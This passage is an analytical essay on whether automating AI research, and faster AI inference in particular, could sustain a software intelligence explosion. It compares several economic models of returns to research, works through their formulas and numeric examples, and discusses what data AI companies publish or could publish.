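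The loop is harder to sustain if compute for experiments stays fixed. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, a common version of the formula gives labour only a third of the influence on research. When AI adds labour but no experiment compute, *r* is then only a third of its estimated value, or 0.42 and 0.63 for their two fields. If labour can't fully replace experiments, the returns eventually fall to zero. In one such case, from Forethought's article on compute bottlenecks, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would make software progress only about 30 times as fast.

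### Why Tadepalli needs two conditions

Full automation is also a large assumption, since people still do much of the work at AI companies. Tadepalli's model drops it. He tracks the level of AI technology, *A*, which affects the cost of AI labour and the range of tasks that AI can do:

- rate of progress = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)
- share of tasks that only people can do = *A*^(−μ)
- efficiency, or work done per unit of compute = *c* × *A*^η

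*R* is research output, and δ and *c* are constants. If λ is below one, researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The larger β is, the faster ideas become harder to find. The exponents μ and η measure how much advances in technology improve capability and efficiency, respectively. A 1 per cent rise in *A* shrinks the human-only share by μ per cent and raises efficiency by η per cent.

With the number of people and chips fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if both of these ratios are above one:

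- efficiency returns = λη ÷ β
- capability returns = λμ ÷ ((1 − σ)β)

Here σ is again an elasticity of substitution, but between research tasks. Tadepalli assumes it is below one, so extra work on one task can't fully make up for too little on another. A higher σ makes the capability condition easier to meet because a shortage of human work holds research back less.

The efficiency returns are *r* applied to inference. The capability returns are similar, but are measured in doublings of the most research a laboratory could do if AI labour were unlimited. The lower of the two ratios determines whether progress eventually speeds up. If it is 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research, after allowing for duplicated work, raises the growth rate of technology by about 5 per cent in the long run, whereas at 0.9 the growth rate falls by about 7 per cent.

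Tadepalli defines efficiency more broadly than an inference engineer would. Most people, including Eth and Davidson, would call a new model more capable if it wrote better code for the same money. Tadepalli would call it more efficient, because AI could already write code and each dollar now buys more useful work. In his sense, capability grows only when AI takes over a task people previously had to do. His definition assumes that one excellent result is worth some number of adequate ones, which he rejects for research as a whole but finds easier to accept within a single task.

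A faster kernel therefore raises efficiency, but so does better judgement about which experiment to run, if AI already chooses experiments. Any condition on efficiency in his results therefore covers more than kernels.

### A worked example

Research output in this model depends on human labour, *L*, the automated share of tasks, α, and effective compute, *X*, which is AI labour measured in equivalent human researchers. Up to a certain level of automation, it is:

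*R* = [α^(1/σ) × *X*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × *L*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

That formula applies as long as α is no greater than *X*/(*L* + *X*). Above that, output is *L* + *X*. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61. With human labour set to 1, research without AI produces 1. The table shows the effect of a threefold gain in inference efficiency, which raises effective compute from 10 to 30.

| Share of tasks automated | Output with *X* = 10 | Output with *X* = 30 | Output with unlimited *X* |
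|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| 95% | 11 | 30.8 | About 2,200 |
| 99% | 11 | 31 | About 134,000 |

With half the tasks automated, tripling the AI labour raises output by only 17 per cent, because people still do the other half. Each of their tasks gets a tenth as much labour as an automated one before the gain, and a thirtieth afterwards. Even unlimited AI labour would leave output below 6. What economists call the Baumol effect limits the gains from improving efficiency alone: as some tasks become very productive, the ones that can't keep up come to limit total output.

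With 95 per cent of tasks automated, the same gain raises output 2.8-fold. Before the gain, AI labour is the scarcer input. It supplies 10.5 units per automated task (10 ÷ 0.95), while people would supply 20 per task (1 ÷ 0.05) if they worked only on the remaining 5 per cent. Some people therefore help with automated tasks until every task gets 11 units, so the simpler formula applies. After the gain, AI supplies 31.6 units per automated task and people supply 20 for each of the others. The smaller supply of human labour limits research slightly, so output is a little below 31.

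The column for *X* = 10 shows why capability alone isn't enough either. Raising automation from 50 to 95 per cent increases output from 4.3 to 11, but raising it further to 99 per cent adds nothing. The AI can then do more kinds of work, but the company has no more AI labour to do it with, and only better efficiency can supply more on the same chips.

### Putting numbers on the two conditions

Nobody can observe λ, η, μ or β directly. But if research effort and technology both grew at steady rates in the past, the ratios reduce to quantities we can at least try to measure. The efficiency returns then equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

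Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns at 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52, by dividing efficiency growth (0.92) by growth in research effort (0.86). He measures growth with natural logarithms. The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the 3.22-fold annual software gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated from inference prices, which is 1.17 in logarithms. The other half is split equally among three estimates of training efficiency: 0.99 for language models, 0.92 for image recognition and 0.09 for the part of progress that doesn't depend on scale. For research effort, he uses staff growth at leading laboratories.

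For the loop to sustain itself, efficiency must grow faster than staff did, which means more than about 2.4-fold a year. The table applies this test to each estimate and to two of the other figures worked out earlier from price data.

| Evidence | Annual efficiency gain | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Part of training progress that doesn't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |
| Inference prices, with a larger correction for better chips | 2.0-fold | 0.8 |
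| Image-recognition training | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Tadepalli's weighted average | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Language-model training | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Inference prices, as Gundlach and colleagues corrected them | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Epoch AI's 13-fold price fall, with assumed markups | 6.1-fold | 2.1 |

The inference estimate gives 1.17 ÷ 0.86, or about 1.36. It is the only one of Tadepalli's four estimates that measures the right kind of efficiency, which is a reason to prefer it to the average. But its 90 per cent interval gives returns from 0.5 to 2.2, even if we treat the staff figure as exact. The correction for chips that are better at running agents would also bring the 1.36 below one. Some of the efficiency gain may come from distilling large models that took ever more compute to train. Tadepalli removes the effect of growing training compute from his capability estimate, but the price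 data are adjusted only for cheaper hardware.

The lowest figure in the table comes from researchers who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. They explained a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but about 2.6-fold of it came from changes that help more at larger scale. If that pattern holds, better algorithms may do little for a laboratory whose training compute has stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues offer a more hopeful explanation, which is that companies looked for algorithms that would exploit more compute because they expected to have more every year. With fixed compute, they might look for different ones. Leaving the lowest figure out of Tadepalli's average would raise the efficiency returns to about 1.24.

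For capability, Tadepalli needed to know how quickly the human-only share of research is shrinking. No public list of research tasks records which ones AI can do, so he used METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days, a growth rate of 1.93 a year.

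He then estimated how working hours are spread over short and long tasks. He fitted a Pareto distribution, in which every doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the work that remains. With his estimate of 1.31 for the exponent, that fraction is 60 per cent. If people still do 40 per cent of the work, one doubling leaves them 16 per cent and the next about 6 per cent. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to training compute, which would stop growing in a software intelligence explosion. The capability returns are then:

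(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

The 0.39 is 1 − σ. Tadepalli's published figure is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The whole interval is above 0.39, but the exponent behind it depends on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. METR's tasks are also tidier than real research, with clear goals and automatic scoring. The lowest exponent Tadepalli considers, 0.52, would reduce the capability returns to about 1.4. A σ of zero, meaning that extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another, would also reduce them to about 1.4. Both together would reduce them to about 0.5.

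Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from ranges for the six inputs. The results were:

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions met | 49% |
| Only capability fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency fast enough | 7% |
| Neither fast enough | 7% |

He warns against treating 49 per cent as the probability of a software intelligence explosion, because the figure depends on the model being right and on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, much of which is old or noisy. Different ranges would give a different percentage.

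He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because its returns were the lower of the two in 80 per cent of draws. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth met both conditions, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning the other five inputs would remove 24 per cent. This is a strong reason to measure inference efficiency better, though the result depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs and on treating a better answer as more efficient work.

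Tadepalli names several limits, the biggest being that his model leaves out experiment compute. If he counted its growth as part of research effort, the growth rate of effort would rise from 0.86 to about 1.15 and the efficiency returns would fall to 0.8. Even the inference estimate would be only 1.02. He also compares data from different periods, since the staff figures start in late 2022 and the inference prices in April 2024. In his model, people always keep some tasks, so it can't describe full automation. An AI with much better research taste than any person would count only as more efficient, which leaves out the kind of explosion some forecasters consider most likely.

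The staff figure has another weakness for studying inference, because it covers everyone at a laboratory while the efficiency figure covers only one result of their work. If inference teams have grown faster than the rest of the laboratory, their returns are lower than 1.36 suggests.

### When several loops add up

Cunningham and colleagues don't divide research into tasks. They trace how each improvement affects the next and express every link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 per cent. In their basic model, better training algorithms affect further discoveries directly, because past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. They also make AI more capable, which speeds up research. Progress accelerates by itself if:

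direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on discoveries) > 1

Suppose algorithms improve by 1 per cent. If the direct effect adds 0.4 per cent to the rate of discovery, and more capable AI adds another 0.4, discoveries come 0.8 per cent faster. That is less than the 1 per cent improvement, so the percentage growth rate falls. The total has to exceed 1 per cent for growth to speed up.

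To compare this with real data, they rearranged the condition into three factors whose product must be more than one. The first, the returns to research, is about 1, since training efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. The second, the effect of algorithms on capability, is about 6.5 with capability measured on Epoch AI's index. The third is how much one more point on that index adds to research effort. It has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so by this test, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research effort about 15 per cent more productive for the loop to sustain itself.

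Their rough estimate is that each point raised productivity by 9 per cent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with Anthropic's first coding agent. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If the staff got no benefit from Claude at the start, a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded. To reach the threshold, Claude would have had to make them about nine times as productive.

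Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If Anthropic's research was not yet twice as fast, as the company later judged, the result would be about 4 per cent a point or less. But an average since early 2025 could hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues expect each new point to be worth more than the last.

The threshold is uncertain too. Their table of evidence includes an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, counting every kind of improvement. That rate would roughly double the returns to research and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent estimate would exceed but the 4 per cent one still would not. So the calculation is decent evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration up to mid-2026, but it doesn't rule one out soon afterwards.

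Another of their formulas shows how much the result depends on inference spending. Older data suggest that one more point on the index is worth roughly as much as 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. A company that divides its money sensibly spends more on whatever adds most to research, so the share it spends on inference indicates how much those extra AI researchers help. Even if a point is worth 30 per cent more researchers, inference would have to take about half of all research spending to reach the 15 per cent threshold. No laboratory has published that share.

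### Inference as its own loop

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues separate inference efficiency from training efficiency. More capable AI improves both. Better inference software gives the company more AI labour on the same chips, and the company can use that labour to improve either kind of efficiency. The table gives invented strengths for these links.

| A 1 per cent rise in | speeds up discoveries about | by | through |
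|---|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency | Training | 0.5% | Earlier discoveries |
| Training efficiency | Training | 0.35% | More capable AI |
| Training efficiency | Inference | 0.3% | More capable AI |
| Inference efficiency | Training | 0.2% | More AI labour |
| Inference efficiency | Inference | 0.7% | Earlier discoveries and more AI labour |

Capabilities keep accelerating if the core loop and the inference loop add up to more than one. With these numbers, they are:

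- core loop: 0.35 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.7
- inference loop: (0.2 × 0.3) ÷ ((1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.7)) = 0.4

The total is 1.1, so cheaper inference brings the system above the threshold, although neither loop would reach it alone. If extra AI labour helped training research only half as much, the inference loop would shrink to 0.2 and the total to 0.9. If the extra labour didn't help at all, only the core loop would remain.

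Inference could then still improve faster and faster, if the links in its own loop were strong enough, without making AI more capable. Agents would find cheaper ways to run themselves, and the extra agents would find still cheaper ways, but none would discover how to train a better model. This would not be an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish the narrow skills that help improve algorithms from the broad skills that matter to the economy. Writing kernels is an example of a narrow skill.

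"Faster AI Inference and the Intelligence Explosion" argues that the inference loop is weak at present, citing METR's NanoGPT experiment, in which the agents' progress roughly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. That result suggests that the link from AI labour to training discoveries weakens quickly as a company adds more labour.

This evidence is relevant because the link in question concerns training research. But the experiment gave one agent at a time a single, well-tuned program, whereas a laboratory can move its extra agents to other problems when they get stuck. OpenAI probably would not have raised the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents 100-fold if extra agents had stopped being useful after the first few thousand dollars. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a low value for one agent on one problem than for a whole company.

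### Why the two papers reach different answers

Both papers conclude that automating AI research is not enough to cause an explosion, and that the evidence is too weak for a firm forecast. They disagree about whether an explosion requires gains in inference efficiency. In Tadepalli's model, fast progress in capability can't make up for slow progress in efficiency. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the loops add together, so a strong enough core loop could sustain the acceleration without any improvement in inference.

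Much of this disagreement comes from their definitions. Cunningham and colleagues count it as a gain in capability when a smarter AI can do the work of several ordinary ones. Tadepalli would call most of the same gain efficiency, because the AI does more useful work per unit of compute on tasks it could already do. His result therefore doesn't show whether an explosion requires faster kernels, since even in his model better judgement could replace them.

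Their conclusions also apply to different times. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is now, while Tadepalli asks what happens as technology keeps improving and people do less and less of the research. In the worked example, with half the tasks automated, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises research output by about 0.14 per cent on average. Multiplying that by efficiency returns of 1.07 gives a loop strength of 0.15, far below the strength of one that the loop needs to sustain itself if we ignore further gains in capability. With 95 per cent automated, the same gain raises output by about 0.94 per cent, and the loop strength is almost exactly one. Since Claude leads only about a quarter of Anthropic's research work, the current strength is probably closer to 0.15.

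## How far the gains can go and how quickly each round arrives

A feedback loop that sustains itself this year can still fade next year, because each saving reduces what is left to save. How long the loop lasts depends on how much room each kind of improvement has left, and it looks more sudden from outside when one round of improvements quickly leads to the next.

### Savings with a near ceiling

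A kernel that uses half of a chip's peak speed can at most double in speed, however many agents work on it. Well-tuned kernels have less room to improve. Erdil assumes that an H100 sustains 75 per cent of its rated memory bandwidth, so a perfect kernel would read the weights only a third faster.

| Source of the saving | What sets the ceiling | Most that remains, in an example |
|---|---|---|
| Better kernels | The chip's peak speed | 2 times, starting from half of peak |
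| Lower-precision weights | Roughly one bit per weight | 4 times less to read, starting from 4 bits |
| Speculative decoding | How predictable the text is | 5 tokens per round, if the large model accepts 80 per cent of guesses |
| Fuller batches | The chip's arithmetic speed | Nothing, once the arithmetic units are always busy |
| Smaller models, new architectures, better training | No known limit | Unknown |

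The limit of five tokens comes from the earlier formula for speculative decoding. As the draft gets longer, the average approaches 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 but never exceeds it.

The gains possible under these ceilings partly multiply, and a company that starts with poor software may gain tenfold or more before it runs out of improvements to make. A new chip or model design brings a new set of slow kernels for agents to improve, but much of that work only gets the company back to the percentage of peak speed it had before.

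Nobody knows how small a model could be and still do good research. There must be some limit, since no program could make a pocket calculator think like an expert, but developers don't seem to be close to it. The price of a good score on GPQA Diamond fell 725-fold, and better kernels alone could hardly have produced that drop.

### When one part stops mattering

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of AI development than others, and think this will cause "growth spurts", periods of acceleration that end on their own. In their example, a system depends on two processes whose costs add together, and AI can improve only the second.

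| Improvement in the second process | Cost of the first | Cost of the second | Total | Saving from a further 1 per cent cut in the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 10-fold | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.09% |
| 100-fold | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.01% |

The first tenfold improvement cuts the whole system's cost by a factor of 1.8, and the next by only 1.09. The same arithmetic limits how much one faster kernel can speed up a whole program, but here it also weakens the feedback loop. Suppose progress on the second process speeds itself up at first, with a loop strength of 1.2, and that 0.8 of this comes from the lower total cost. After the tenfold improvement, the 0.8 shrinks to about 0.15 and the loop strength falls to 0.55, far below the 1.0 needed for progress to keep speeding itself up.

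The spurt can resume if AI learns to improve the first process too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in optimising inference, and less with new architectures, which take many resources to test. That makes inference a likely place for a growth spurt. In METR's NanoGPT study, where experiments took most of the budget, cheaper inference would soon have stopped making a difference.

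### Running out of reachable improvements

Even within one process, agents may find only some of the possible improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare this to a robot and a person picking apples from the same tree. The robot works more cheaply but can't reach the high branches. The share of apples left on the tree is:

λ × e^(−*h* − *a*) + (1 − λ) × e^(−*h*)

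Here λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, not the earlier λ for duplicated research. Human effort is *h* and agent effort is *a*, each measured as spending multiplied by how quickly that spending yields apples. Agent effort appears only in the first term, so no amount of spending on agents yields any of the high apples.

Suppose a program has 100 possible improvements and agents can reach 40 of them. People would find about 63 of the 100 for $1 million. Per dollar, agents search the improvements they can reach five times as fast as people do.

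| Budget | Agents alone | People alone | Agents first, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 25 | 18 | 25 |
| $400,000 | 35 | 33 | 39 |
| $1 million | 40 | 63 | 66 |
| $3 million | 40 | 95 | 95 |

The cheapest plan is to stop using the agents after spending about $200,000 on them. By then they have found 25 of the 40 improvements they could find, and another dollar would yield as much if spent on people. In the long run, the agents hardly change the total gains. They make the early gains arrive sooner but don't change people's proportional rate of progress.

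When a better model arrives, progress jumps again because its agents can make improvements that earlier agents couldn't. If the new agents can reach 60 improvements, up to 20 of those are new. A series of such jumps could look like smooth progress from outside, because companies release models often and people's discoveries give agents new things to optimise.

Cunningham and Shetty support the model with examples of shallow gains. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. About 20 worked, and together they cut the time to reach a set standard by about 11 per cent. In the NanoGPT contest, the human-designed training method Muon cut training time by 21 per cent and later spread to models with hundreds of billions of weights. Two AI contributions to the same contest cut it by about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent. An AI-written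 kernel for the protein-folding program AlphaFold beat the best human versions by more than 15 per cent. The experts who set that task said the kernel used much the same strategy as the best human entries but executed it better.

"Faster AI Inference and the Intelligence Explosion" estimates the agents' reach on such problems at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another, so neither figure is precise. Both are also old, and OpenAI's agents have since proved the Navier–Stokes result, which was a hard problem. That proof is consistent with the model, which predicts a jump with each generation, but it makes examples from early 2026 a poor guide to what agents can do now.

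In this model, the loop sustains itself if enough improvements lie just beyond the current AI's reach. Suppose ten improvements let the next AI find eight more, those eight lead to 6.4 more, and so on. The total levels off at 50, including the first ten. If every ten improvements lead to 12 more, the process continues until the remaining improvements become too sparse.

A better kernel speeds up inference, which lets a company run more AI agents and find the easier improvements sooner, but it doesn't make any agent more capable. To find harder improvements, the company has to use the savings for longer reasoning or for training a better AI model. The theoretical model behind this argument ignores any shortage of experiments, and it assumes that people search at random, when in practice they can look for the improvements that agents can't find.

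### How far software could go

Davidson and Houlden of Forethought estimate that once AI can do all AI research, software could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, a factor of between a million and ten thousand trillion.

They first compared how efficiently AI and people learn. A person's lifetime of learning takes very roughly 10^24 operations in the brain. They assumed that training the first AI able to replace AI researchers would take 10^28 operations, which makes it 10,000 times less efficient at learning than a person. To allow for uncertainty, they widened that estimate to between 100 and a million times. Then they guessed how far human learning falls short of the best possible.

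| Possible improvement on human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| Much more experience for a brain of the same size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from physical limits, such as slow nerve signals | 3 to 100 times |
| The best of the differences between people, combined | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
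| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The first row is the largest and the least certain. The brain has about 100 trillion connections but, at one piece of data a second, takes in about a billion pieces in 30 years. The standard rule for language models is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. By that rule, the brain is far too large for the amount of data it learns from, though the rule may not apply to brains.

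Multiplying the rows gives a gain of about 7,000 to 90 trillion times. Davidson and Houlden suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they cut the top of the range to ten billion. Combining this reduced range with the gap between AI and people gives the 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

I would not rely on either end of that range, which its makers call a massive remaining uncertainty. The largest comparable gain they found was a roughly 100-fold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2.

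The estimate is also about training rather than inference. It measures how much better an AI could become with the same training compute, so a company can't use it to work out how many more copies of today's model its chips could ever support.

A distant ceiling can still slow progress early. Davidson and Houlden assume that the returns to research, *r*, fall steadily with each order of magnitude of software improvement and reach zero at the ceiling. With their median starting value of 1.2 and a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, *r* drops below one and progress begins to slow after about 1.8 orders of magnitude, or a 70-fold improvement. Software would keep improving long after that. If *r* started at 2.4, the slowdown would come after 6.4 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden chose the steady decline for simplicity and accept that returns could stay high until very near the ceiling,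 or collapse long before it.

Their simulations gave about a 60 per cent chance that software improvements alone would produce more than three years' worth of AI progress, at the recent pace, in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years' worth. These forecasts start from full automation of AI research, which no company has reached.

### Gains that need more compute

Davidson and Houlden hold compute fixed, but much past software progress may have depended on growing compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their study is the source of the lowest figure in Tadepalli's average.

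Researchers removed improvements from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most improvements individually reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested improvements reduced it by less than a factor of 10, and including published estimates for others brought the total to less than a factor of 100.

They then compared two designs at several sizes: the transformer, which nearly all of today's language models use, and the LSTM, which it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, which takes more training. They extended the trend to about 10^22 operations, their estimate of the training compute of notable models in 2023, and got the following breakdown.

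| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The first two changes help more as compute grows, and on a logarithmic scale they account for 88 per cent of the total. A laboratory that stayed at a small scale would have missed most of this progress. (Tadepalli's 6,930-fold total comes from an earlier version of the paper.)

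The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million weights. Far fewer people have worked on scaling LSTMs than on scaling transformers, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, looked for such effects in past results and judged them negligible. The new experiments are more direct, and I am convinced by them that the effect exists, but less convinced by the figure of 352.

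Some readers take the finding as evidence against a software intelligence explosion. If compute stops growing, algorithms that rely on growing compute stop producing gains. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. With compute and algorithm quality both at 10, capability is 100. Raising algorithm quality to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 unless compute also increases.

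Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 newsletter post, reached a similar conclusion by looking at how AI research is done in practice. It describes getting more out of each chip as a marginal gain and argues that progress depends too much on growing compute to become a self-fulfilling loop. It also says that much of the important work is exploring data and following hunches, which is hard to turn into a score an agent can optimize. A reader who expects a software explosion replied that the forecast the post criticizes already assumes AIs as good as the best people at all of this work. If so, the disagreement is mostly about when such AIs will exist.

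The post also offered a test of the sceptics' view, which implies that companies will devote a shrinking share of compute to research as they serve more customers. According to Anthropic's filing, only about a quarter of its spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. That suggests otherwise, though one half-year can't establish a trend.

The best reply to the worry about scale is that companies sought algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected more chips every year. Cunningham and colleagues think an AI told to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips might find methods that make ever better use of small training runs.

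That is plausible, but nobody has tested it. University laboratories have had small budgets and a strong motive for years, yet the gains at small scale came to under 100-fold in 11 years, or about 1.5-fold a year. But a leading company with fixed compute would still have a lot of it, and a new architecture that was as big an improvement as the transformer was would help the company immediately.

Gundlach and colleagues counted the operations needed for training, so their total leaves out gains from kernels like FlashAttention, which save time without reducing the number of operations. Their finding therefore weakens the case for smarter AI on fixed chips more than the case for cheaper inference.

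### How long one round takes

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time for one trip around a feedback loop its generation time. It varies enormously.

| What AI improves | Time for one round | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The program that runs an agent | Seconds to hours | Small, if the model stays the same |
| A kernel | Days to weeks | Small, up to the chip's peak speed |
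| A new model | Months | Unknown, perhaps very large |
| A new chip | A year or more | Large over several generations |
| A new way of making chips | Decades | Large |

For Jalapeño, the nine months to tapeout came before any factory work.

Growth can reach infinity on a particular date only if generation time shrinks fast enough. In Yudkowsky's series, each round takes half as long as the last, and growth does reach infinity. If the rounds instead took 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they would also shrink towards zero, but the total time would grow without limit. Only a finite number of rounds would fit before any given date, and a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity.

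Whether the gains add up to infinity in a finite time depends much more on how fast the rounds shorten than on the size of each gain. Adding the same small amount each round is enough if the rounds shorten fast enough, but no finite gain is enough if every round takes at least a day. Forethought considers it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short, because training, testing and manufacturing all take some time.

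Growth can still be faster than exponential. Suppose each round takes exactly a month, and software improves by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, 30 per cent in the third and so on. After a year it is about 310 times as good, compared with 3.1 times at a steady 10 per cent a month. The doubling time falls from seven months to less than one and keeps falling, but the curve never becomes vertical. Many economic models leave out this case because they use a smooth equation in which improvements feed back instantly. In those models, any growth faster than exponential ends in a vertical line.

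The conditions in the previous section therefore can't settle whether acceleration will continue. A loop strength above one for a few months is evidence of acceleration during those months, but what happens afterwards depends on returns and generation times that nobody has measured yet.

The Forethought paper sketches a more likely course. Growth starts at the exponential pace that human researchers set. As AI takes over, the rounds get shorter and growth speeds up. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a new, much faster exponential and finally levels off. It could level off well below the greatest possible intelligence, for example because of limits in the chips or in neural networks themselves, or because the AI lacks data about some part of the world. The paper also notes that models that measure only efficiency describe a "labour explosion", in which the number of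 AI workers keeps growing but the workers may be no smarter than before.

Companies can shorten some rounds deliberately. When Davidson and Houlden assumed, in one version of their model, that training time has to halve each time the pace of software progress doubles, their forecasts barely changed. If software would otherwise have to double five times for the pace to double, under this assumption it has to double six times, with the extra doubling spent on shorter training.

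More agents may not shorten rounds as much as such models assume. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises the usual assumption that doubling the number of effective researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. It still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, but argues that forecasts of when also need to estimate how quickly technology improves our ability to use more researchers at once.

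### Quick small gains and slow large ones

In a hypothetical example, a company runs a fast loop and a slow one. In the fast loop, agents improve kernels every week, each time closing half of the remaining gap to a ceiling of three times the original efficiency. In the slow loop, the company finishes a new model every three months, and each model doubles the research a chip can do.

| Time | Fast loop alone | Slow loop alone |
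|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.9 times | No change |
| 3 months | 3 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 3 times | 4 times |
| 1 year | 3 times | 16 times |

The fast loop is ahead for the first few months and then produces no further gains, but it can still speed up the slow loop. Suppose each new model takes two months of research and one month of training. Three times as many agents might make the research about 1.7 times as fast, if they duplicate much of each other's work. A round then takes about 2.15 months, so the company completes five in a year instead of four, and the slow loop produces a 32-fold gain instead of a 16-fold one. This estimate excludes any further speed-up from the new models themselves. Even if research were instant, each round would still take a month of training, so the company could complete at most 12 a year.

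I think the slow loop of developing new models matters more than kernel improvements because its gains can go further. Kernel improvements matter mainly for how much they speed up that loop. If research on the next model is waiting for experiments, extra agents won't speed it up much.

This assessment would change if one loop were both quick and open-ended. A model that could keep learning new skills while in use, without a new training run, might come close. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI built to score well on narrow optimisation tasks could discover an algorithm for this kind of learning.

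## What to track and whether to limit efficiency

AI companies can measure most of what determines the strength of the feedback loop, but outsiders mostly can't. Four figures would resolve much of the disagreement: how much inference compute a company spends on research, how fast inference is getting cheaper at a fixed level of performance, how much of each efficiency gain came from AI, and how much research each unit of compute produces. So far, companies have published only small parts of this data.

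### What researchers want and what companies publish

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measurements of how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still supervise it. Cunningham and colleagues have an economic model and ask companies for the numbers it requires. Anthropic's September 2026 post covers Claude's part in the company's research, the monitoring of its agents, and the share of compute that goes to safety.

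| Figure | Cunningham and colleagues ask for | Chan and colleagues propose | Companies have published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference compute for research | Spending by research area, over time | Compute for internal agents, separate from compute for customers | OpenAI: a 100-fold rise in the share used for coding, but not the share itself |
| Efficiency at fixed performance | Training compute of new models | Yearly fall in operations needed, ideally for both training and inference | OpenAI: savings from a few selected changes |
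| Part of the gains that AI found | Share of technical advances | Trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams | Anthropic: share of work that Claude leads |
| Research output per unit of compute | Managers' estimates of progress with more staff or compute | Nothing direct | OpenAI: experiments per researcher |

Cunningham and colleagues wrote "No data available" in their table's row for inference compute's share of research spending. Anthropic may be close to having that number. According to Mint, safety work received about 6 per cent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, and about 12 per cent of the compute used for the AI-driven part. To calculate the 12 per cent, Anthropic must have estimated the total compute used for the AI-driven part. Publishing that total, split into inference and experiments, would supply most of the missing data.

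Even a complete account of compute can mislead when efficiency is changing. If inference needs a third as much compute and a company runs twice as many agents, the compute its agents use falls by a third while its AI labour doubles. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency gains distort this measure. They also suggest tracking compute as a share of all research spending, but a bigger training run or more expensive chips would raise that share without any new automation. Outsiders have trouble measuring even a company's total compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and it is debatable whose compute that is.

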